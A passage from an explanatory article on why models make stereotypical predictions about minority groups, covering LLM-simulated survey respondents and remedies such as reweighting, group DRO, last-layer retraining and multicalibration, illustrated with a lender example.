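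Using a label can be reasonable, since income does help predict who owns stocks. Wang and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on real people's answers for comparison and gave it the same mismatched records. It also followed the labels, but it used the earlier answers more than the language models did. Its predictions, grouped by respondents' real attributes, reproduced 27% of the real group differences in a Pew Research Center survey, compared with 12% for the median language model.

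### Too little variety among similar people

A model that relies too heavily on a profile will give similar people nearly the same answer. Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured this in *Answering the persona, not the person*, with 14,000 respondents from 28 European countries. Each simulated respondent had the recorded attributes of one real person, including country and personal values, and answered the same 15 attitude questions. The table sets the total variance of the real answers to 1.

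| Variance in answers | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the profile | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Left over among people with the same profile | 0.81 | about 0.27 | about 0.17 |

The approximate figures come from the share of variance in each model's answers that the profile explains, which is 69.5% for Gemini and 73.1% for GPT-5-mini. Differences between profiles account for two to three times as much variance as they do among real people, while simulated people with the same profile differ far less than real ones do. Asking the model repeatedly does not make up the difference, since it added only 12% of the variation found among real people with the same profile.

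Preference tuning is a plausible reason that language models give the majority's answer. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2024 study in which RLHF greatly reduced the variety of a model's output, but they stress that their own data do not show that preference tuning is the cause.

Uncommon answers can disappear altogether. In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to imitate 1,500 American adults who had taken a real survey. On a question about local zoning rules, 29% of the real respondents said they didn't know or weren't sure, but none of the simulated ones did.

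### Are group differences exaggerated or erased?

Studies disagree about what happens to the differences between groups when models simulate survey answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested two Claude and two Llama models on questions from a US survey and a survey of 63 countries. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median gap between the highest and lowest group was 2.3 times the real gap in the US data and 2.5 times in the international data. Political views explain about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers.

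Part of this exaggeration may come from the sample sizes. The real figures use the full surveys, while the simulated ones use only about 100 people per question, and small groups differ more by chance. Even if everyone answered at random, seven political categories would seem to explain about 6% of the variation among 100 people. That can't account for the 67%, but it could account for much of the typical excess in the US data, which was only 3 to 10 points.

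Wang and colleagues found that the simulated differences between groups were smaller than the real ones. Even when each model received the respondent's own record, the median simulated difference was only about a fifth of the real one. Black respondents were 20 percentage points less likely than White respondents to think that the federal government should not make reducing economic inequality a priority, but 7 of the 11 models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. Some differences changed direction. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but 7 models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say so.

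How researchers read the models' answers could explain some of the conflict. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, and a model gives members of these groups a 52% and 48% probability of supporting it. The real difference is 20 points, but averaging the model's probabilities gives a difference of 4 points, while taking the most likely answer for each simulated person gives 100. Wang and colleagues averaged probabilities, while the figures for Claude Sonnet come from single answers. However, Chen and colleagues also found that models overused group labels when asked for probabilities, so the choice of questions and models probably matters too.

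A simulation can also get the amount of difference between groups roughly right but be wrong about which groups differ. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared simulated and real answers on four attitudes in five countries. The models came close to the centre of the real answers but rarely reproduced which groups were similar and which were different.

### When the total is right and the groups are wrong

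Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* that a simulated sample can match the population's average while being wrong about every group in it. Suppose two parties of equal size support a policy at rates of 90% and 10%, and the simulation gives 75% and 25%. Overall support is 50% in both cases, but each party's figure is off by 15 points. The errors cancel because they are in opposite directions, which can happen with groups of any size. In the lender's problem, by contrast, the overall figure hides errors because the minority is small.

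The GPT-4o-mini test came close to this. The model's estimate of approval of President Trump was 39%, against 42% in the real survey. But its estimate of disapproval was too high among Black respondents (85% instead of 70%) and too low among those whose race was recorded as "other" (40% instead of 60%). The real figures for such small groups are uncertain, but probably not uncertain enough to explain both errors.

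A newer test by the same polling company, Verasight, had larger errors for political groups than for the population as a whole. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, built 1,000 simulated adults from census records and used GPT-5.4 to answer 16 questions for them. The average error was 6.6 points overall, 10.4 for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. The simulated answers for both parties were too close to an even split.

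The language model may not be responsible for all of this. Census records don't include political views, so Morris and colleagues used separate statistical models to assign each simulated person a party, an ideology and a past vote. Those models could have given some simulated Democrats a conservative ideology or a vote for Trump, which would make the parties more alike before GPT-5.4 answered any questions. Verasight also sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

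Adding detail to the prompt doesn't reliably make a model more accurate about each group. In a test on US respondents, *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) found that including demographic attributes could shift errors from one group to another while overall agreement looked stable. Correcting the overall result can also shift errors between groups. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a case where such a correction reduced the bias for non-Hispanic White respondents by 44.7% but increased it for women by 58.5%.

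### Where simulated groups hold up

Simulations do better on questions whose answers depend largely on a person's circumstances. In the Pew survey, the median model tested by Wang and colleagues reproduced 76% of the real group differences in matters such as savings and debts, but only 22% of those in attitudes. For household income, the simulated differences were 71% as large as the real ones.

Suchecki and Florès also found that the models' lack of variety can be useful. The simulated answers correlated more strongly with the typical answer for a profile (0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini) than real people's answers did (0.44). They correlated much less with the answers of the real person behind each profile (0.28 and 0.26). The researchers conclude that such simulations can help compare broad segments of a population, but can't stand in for individuals or show how people within a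 segment differ.

Training a model on real answers can make it fairly even in accuracy across some groups. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) tuned a simulator on a small pilot survey and tested it on 1,392 people. The distance between simulated and real answers, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.16 for men and 0.20 for women, and it was similar across three age groups. It was larger for conservatives (0.27) and liberals (0.31), so good results by sex and age did not guarantee good results by political orientation.

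Newer and larger models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 on the Pew survey. The best of all the models they tested reproduced about 60% of the real group differences, compared with 82% for the simple statistical model. But the statistical model can only be trained on real people's answers to the question, and the main reason for simulating people is to avoid the expense of collecting those answers.

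## Which remedies address which cause

A remedy for one cause of stereotypical predictions can be useless or harmful for another. Suppose the lender increases the weight on the minority's records until both groups have equal total weight. The group-blind model's prediction for applicants with an employment gap rises from 41.2% to 60%, halfway between the two groups' true rates, so a lender with a 50% threshold now approves all of these applicants. Minority accuracy rises from 55% to 85%, but majority accuracy falls from 75% to 65% and overall accuracy from 74.4% to 65.6%. The model still can't distinguish the groups, so reweighting reduces errors for one group by increasing them for the other.

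### Training longer and weighting the minority

Bachoc and colleagues measured a delay in learning the minority group. Longer training makes up for this delay, and a faster optimiser can shorten it. Neither helps once accuracy on held-out minority examples has levelled off.

Reweighting can shorten the same delay. It replaces the ordinary average loss with

weighted loss = (1/n) × Σᵢ ωᵢ × (loss on example i),

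where the weight ωᵢ is usually inversely proportional to the share of the data that example i's group or class makes up. To make the lender's two groups count equally, each majority record gets a weight of about 0.52 and each minority record about 16.7.

If the lender's model has a separate correction for minority members, these weights no longer force a compromise between the two groups. In the earlier training run, the prediction for minority applicants with a gap first fell and then took 1,262 steps to reach 79%. With the weights, it never falls and reaches 79% after 139 steps. The prediction for majority applicants with a gap improves more slowly, taking 45 steps to drop below 50% instead of 8. Both runs end at the correct predictions of 40% for the majority and 80% for the minority.

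*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, an analysis from January 2026, explains this effect in networks. In its experiment on handwritten digits, each majority class had 100 training images and each minority class had 10. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the majority classes from each other by step 40, majority from minority classes by step 150, and the minority classes from each other only at step 183. With the re-weighted loss, it had made balanced progress on all three distinctions by about step 70.

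The theory replaces the network with a simpler model that can fit any set of labels. The time this model needs to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly the distinction shows up in the labels, which depends on the number of examples. If majority classes have R times as many examples as minority classes, the delay between the first and last distinctions, as a multiple of the time the first one took, is

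√R − 1 without weights, and √2 × √(R + 1) / (√R + 1) − 1 with weights.

The second formula assumes weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency. These weights reduce the delay from 2.16 to 0.13 at R = 10, and from 9 to 0.29 at R = 100. The weighted delay never exceeds √2 − 1, or about 0.41. In the digit experiment, the unweighted delay was (183 − 40)/40, or about 3.6, so the theory predicts the order of learning better than its timing. The theory assumes squared loss and plain gradient descent, while the experiment used cross-entropy and Adam.

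The benefit of reweighting is temporary in a network large enough to fit every training example. Under squared loss, the weighted and unweighted versions both end with zero error on every example, so the weights no longer have any effect. Earlier work cited in the analysis finds that, under cross-entropy, training for long enough also leads to the same classifier whatever the weights. Reweighting a large network therefore works best with early stopping, which conflicts with advice to train for as long as possible.

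Resampling has a similar effect. A developer can draw minority examples more often, which on average is equivalent to weighting them, or discard majority examples until the groups are equal. Discarding would leave the lender with 60 of its 1,000 records. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) reports that the better choice depends on the dataset. Discarding examples to balance the classes can greatly lower accuracy for the worst-performing group on Waterbirds, while drawing rare examples more often or weighting them more heavily can do so on CelebA.

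### Training on the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes the goal of training. It chooses the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of [ max over groups g of (average loss in group g) ].

Sagawa and colleagues' version for neural networks uses every group in each training step but gives more weight to groups with high past losses. The method needs a group label for every training example.

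A model can have low loss in its worst group and still be wrong about some groups, because some groups' outcomes are harder to predict. Even if the lender predicts the true rates, its average squared loss is 0.165 for the majority and 0.125 for the minority. If the model is group-blind, group DRO leads it to predict 50% for everyone with a gap, which gives both groups a loss of 0.17. This prediction is 10 points too high for the majority and 30 too low for the minority.

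If the model can represent both patterns, the majority is the worst group even when its predictions are perfect. Any prediction above about 52% for minority applicants with a gap then satisfies the objective, although the true rate is 80%. Sagawa and colleagues propose adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant the developer chooses. With C = 1, this adds 0.03 to the majority's loss and 0.18 to the minority's, which makes the minority the worst group and keeps training focused on it. Training can then leave errors on the majority instead.

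Large networks can also satisfy the objective by memorising the minority's examples. Sagawa and colleagues counter this with early stopping and a strong penalty on large weights, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026). Lower loss also doesn't guarantee better output. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to assign codes and sub-codes to text. Standard group DRO reduced the average group loss but lowered the two task scores by 2.11 and 1.35 points.

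### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a typical classifier combines features that the earlier layers extract. A network trained on Waterbirds may have learned to detect both the bird and the background, but its last layer may rely too heavily on the background. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed, keeps the earlier layers fixed and fits a new last layer on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group. This takes little compute and needs group labels only for the held-out data. DFR can't help if the earlier layers never learned the relevant feature.

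Some studies found that retraining helped even when the held-out data seemed as imbalanced as the original data. Hill and colleagues first suspected that each class's features shrink towards a single point dominated by the majority, but they found no strong evidence of this during training of normal length. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training data and the held-out data. Retraining helped significantly only when the held-out data were better balanced than the original training data. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the better balance, which retraining can introduce with little computation.

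Making groups closer to equal in size can lower worst-group accuracy. Hill and colleagues saw this on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

### When nobody has recorded the groups

Several methods guess the groups from a model's behaviour. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes Just Train Twice (JTT), which treats the examples an early model gets wrong as a stand-in for the minority and gives them more weight in a second round of training. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) describes GEORGE, which clusters the features of an ordinarily trained network and then applies group DRO to the clusters. GIC learns which attribute separates the groups by using a comparison dataset with a different mix of groups, according to *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026).

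Automatic feature reweighting retrains the last layer, giving each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the first model assigned to the correct answer. A larger γ shifts more of the weight to examples with low p. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as one in the same class with p = 0.95.

Looking at a model's errors is a good way to find the minority only when the outcome is nearly certain, as with the species of a bird. The lender's stereotypical predictor is wrong about 256 applicants on average, and only 13.5 of them, or 5%, belong to the minority. Most of the rest are majority applicants with a gap who repaid. If the lender doubled the weight of the 206 misjudged applicants with a gap, the group-blind prediction would rise from 41.2% to 58.4% for everyone with a gap, and the lender would approve them all.

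Guessing which images belong to the minority group is also hard when the group is very small. Delzer and Bender grouped images with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters maps of the image regions that influenced a network's decisions. In one dataset, the method put 30 images in a minority group whose true size was 10, and only 6 of the 30 belonged there. In another, it clustered faces by background colour instead of gender.

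Even methods that train without group labels often use them to choose the final model, and every method compared in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) did so. GEORGE can avoid this by choosing the model that does best on its worst cluster, but the quality of that choice depends on how well the clusters match the real groups.

### How the methods compare

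*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) compares many of these methods with a new one that selects a tenth of the training data without using group labels. This method first trains a model to rely on the shortcut, then favours examples that the shortcut doesn't explain. The table shows the results for Waterbirds.

| Method | Group labels used | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
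|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, balanced classes | None | 81.2% | 98.0% |
| Ordinary training, balanced groups | Training and validation | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | Validation | 92.1% | 96.7% |
| JTT | Validation | 86.0% | 93.6% |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 95.7% |
| Selected tenth of the data | None | 91.9% | 92.8% |

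The figures for group DRO, DFR, JTT and GEORGE come from earlier papers, so differences in training may explain part of the ranking, including GEORGE's apparent failure to beat ordinary training. Fazla and Hashemi also tested the simplest remedy, training on a random tenth of the data with balanced groups. It reached 92.7% worst-group accuracy, slightly above their own method. Their method had a clearer lead on coloured digits, where 99.5% of the training examples followed the shortcut.

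These benchmarks usually contain far more than the 30 minority examples a lender might have. Delzer and Bender tested a harder case, with only 8 training and 2 validation images from each minority group in eight of their nine datasets. Before any correction, most of their networks classified every training image correctly, yet worst-group accuracy on test images was below 10% in four datasets.

Even with correct group labels, DFR raised the mean of the group accuracies, averaged over the nine datasets, only from 64.7% to 68.8%, and group DRO raised it to 71.3%. DFR is limited because the size of the smallest group caps how many examples its balanced set can include from every other group. Group DRO was at a disadvantage too, because Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that had already learned the shortcut rather than from the start of training.

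The best method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, reached 84.1%. It adds altered versions of the training images to break the link between the shortcut and the outcome, and it needs no group labels. However, it reduced worst-group accuracy on one medical dataset from 42.1% to 36.2%. Bender helped develop the method, so a test by another team would be useful.

If a minority group has only two validation images, a model's measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right half the time would get both images right in a quarter of such tests. A developer who relies on this measurement can therefore easily choose the wrong version of a good method, and no training objective fixes that problem.

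### Correcting the scores afterwards

Multicalibration can repair a finished model if the relevant groups appear in the records. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, first describe a simple version that checks each group's average. If the average score of a group S differs from its observed outcome rate by more than a tolerance, the update is

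new score = old score + (observed rate in S − average score in S)

for every member of S, with scores kept between 0 and 1. The procedure repeats this until every group passes.

Getting the minority group's average score right isn't enough. Starting from the group-blind model, this version would add 19.4 points to every minority score. After further updates, the scores would end near 100% for minority applicants without a gap and 70% for those with one. The average would be the correct 85%, but both scores would be 10 points off.

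Full multicalibration applies the update separately to each set of group members with similar scores. Minority applicants with a score of 41.2% repay 80% of the time, so the procedure adds 38.8 points to their scores. It then subtracts 1.2 points from the scores of majority applicants with a gap. These updates produce the representative predictor, provided the lender knows each applicant's group and has enough records to estimate the true rates.

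Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the procedure stops after a limited number of updates, because each one brings the scores closer to the true rates overall. Their bound on the number of examples needed grows as 1/(α^5.5 γ^1.5), where α is the tolerance and γ is the smallest group's share. Making the smallest group's share one tenth as large multiplies the bound by about 32, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45.

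Ordinary training often makes multicalibration post-processing unnecessary. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. On tabular data about people, the algorithms didn't improve the worst group's calibration for simple neural networks. They could help large image and language models, and models that were initially poorly calibrated. The algorithms needed held-out data and careful tuning to avoid overfitting.

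Hansen and colleagues also found that isotonic regression sometimes did nearly as well. This older method fits one rising curve from scores to outcome rates for the whole population. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) found it a strong baseline too. But isotonic regression gives equal scores the same correction, so it cannot separate the lender's two groups at 41.2%.

Engineers at Meta have since tried to make multicalibration more practical. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) attribute the method's limited use in industry to the need to list groups by hand, the difficulty of applying it to large systems, and the risk of harming other measures of performance. Their algorithm doesn't need a list of protected groups, and they report that it often improves those other measures.

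### More examples or more information

Collecting more minority data is the direct remedy for high variance, but not for missing information. If the number of minority applicants with a gap rose from 15 to 60, a repayment rate estimated from them alone would typically be off by about 5 percentage points instead of 10. But the extra records would raise the group-blind model's prediction only from 41.2% to 44.4%.

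That model needs a better feature, such as the reason for each gap, or the group label where the law allows it. Neither adds minority examples, so both work best with more data.

### Whether the majority has to lose accuracy

The lender's group-blind model cannot avoid the trade-off, because it gives every applicant with a gap the same prediction. The trade-off disappears once the features reveal the group and the model is flexible enough to use them.

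Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove more generally that, for any collection of large enough groups and any set of existing predictors, some multicalibrated predictor has a squared error at most 6α above that of the best predictor in the set, where α is the calibration tolerance. This is good evidence that conflict isn't inevitable, but the bound is loose. With a tolerance of 0.01, it allows an increase of 0.06, which is 25 times the stereotypical predictor's excess risk of 0.0024.

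The Waterbirds results also suggest that how much accuracy the majority loses depends on the method. Balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy by nearly 9 points without lowering the average. Group DRO's average was 4.5 points below ordinary training's, though the two figures come from different papers. These averages include the minority groups, so they don't measure the majority's loss exactly.

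### Hiding a difference without removing it

Some interventions make a model's predictions look more equal by deleting information about the group. Null-space projection, for example, removes the directions in a network's internal representation that predict group membership. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) compared eight methods while varying the make-up of the training data. No method was best in every setting, but reweighting was among the strongest at classifying the sentiment of tweets in two varieties of English, and null-space projection was among the weakest.

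Deleting information can help when that information is only a shortcut. Delzer and Bender tested a related method that removes the direction associated with a misleading feature, such as a watermark. It improved the mean of the group accuracies on all nine datasets. But if the groups really differ in outcomes, the model may need the deleted direction.

Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, a study from November 2026, examine this problem in models that predict how students learn. They give the smallest possible increase in squared error from removing the difference between two groups' average predictions:

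minimum extra error = p₀p₁Δ² / R².

Here p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares, Δ is the difference in the best model's average predictions, and R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the model's inputs explain. With equal groups and a difference of 10 points, removing the difference adds 0.003 to the error if R² is 0.8 and 0.01 if it is 0.25. Removing a given difference adds more error when the inputs predict group membership less well.

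Suppose the lender's records identify each borrower's group perfectly, so R² is 1, and the lender removes from its predictions the 20-point difference between the groups' average repayment rates. The formula gives an extra error of only 0.0012. But the correction that adds the least error lowers every minority prediction by 19.4 points and raises every majority prediction by 0.6. Overall error barely reflects this harm because the minority is so small, which is also why overall accuracy can hide a stereotypical predictor.

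Hounzinhin and colleagues tested erasing the group direction on three educational datasets. Afterward, models of how students' learning changes over time predicted almost no difference between groups, although the data showed one. In a different kind of network, which predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly, most of the difference remained because the output also depended on the skill being tested. Correcting the output removed the difference but raised the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, by 0.021 on average.

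This error makes students in the group that is behind appear more likely to succeed than they are, so a tutoring program that offers help to students with low predicted success will offer this group less help. It may also give them exercises that are too hard and end their practice too soon.

In a simulated tutor with simulated students, the program's goal and the amount of help available mattered more than whether the model had lost its group information. Some policies narrowed the gap between groups by reducing what one group learned, which the researchers call levelling down. Setting a minimum level of knowledge for each group guarded against this, and giving extra help to the group that was behind also worked. For the lender too, it is more useful to check whether qualified minority applicants get loans, which equal average predictions don't show.

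### Matching the remedy to the cause

Several causes can occur in the same model, so a developer may need more than one row of this table.

| Cause | Sign | Remedy | What the remedy cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stopped too early | Held-out minority accuracy is still rising | Train longer, or give the minority more weight | Help after held-out accuracy has levelled off |
| Missing information | A new feature or group label improves minority predictions | Add the feature or label | Correct errors in the recorded outcomes |
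| Model too simple | Large errors remain on minority training examples even with a group label | Use a more flexible model or separate models | Make up for a shortage of minority examples |
| Too few minority examples | Minority accuracy is much lower on held-out data than in training | Collect more minority data | Separate groups with identical features |
| Reliance on a shortcut | Accuracy is poor where the shortcut fails | Balance the groups, use group DRO or retrain the last layer | Work reliably with only a handful of minority examples |
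| Wrong scores for a recorded group | Outcome rates differ from scores within the group | Multicalibration | Protect groups that are unrecorded or too small to measure |
| Preference tuning towards one answer | A language model's answers vary less than people's | Use separate reward models for differing groups | Reveal what an unknown user prefers |
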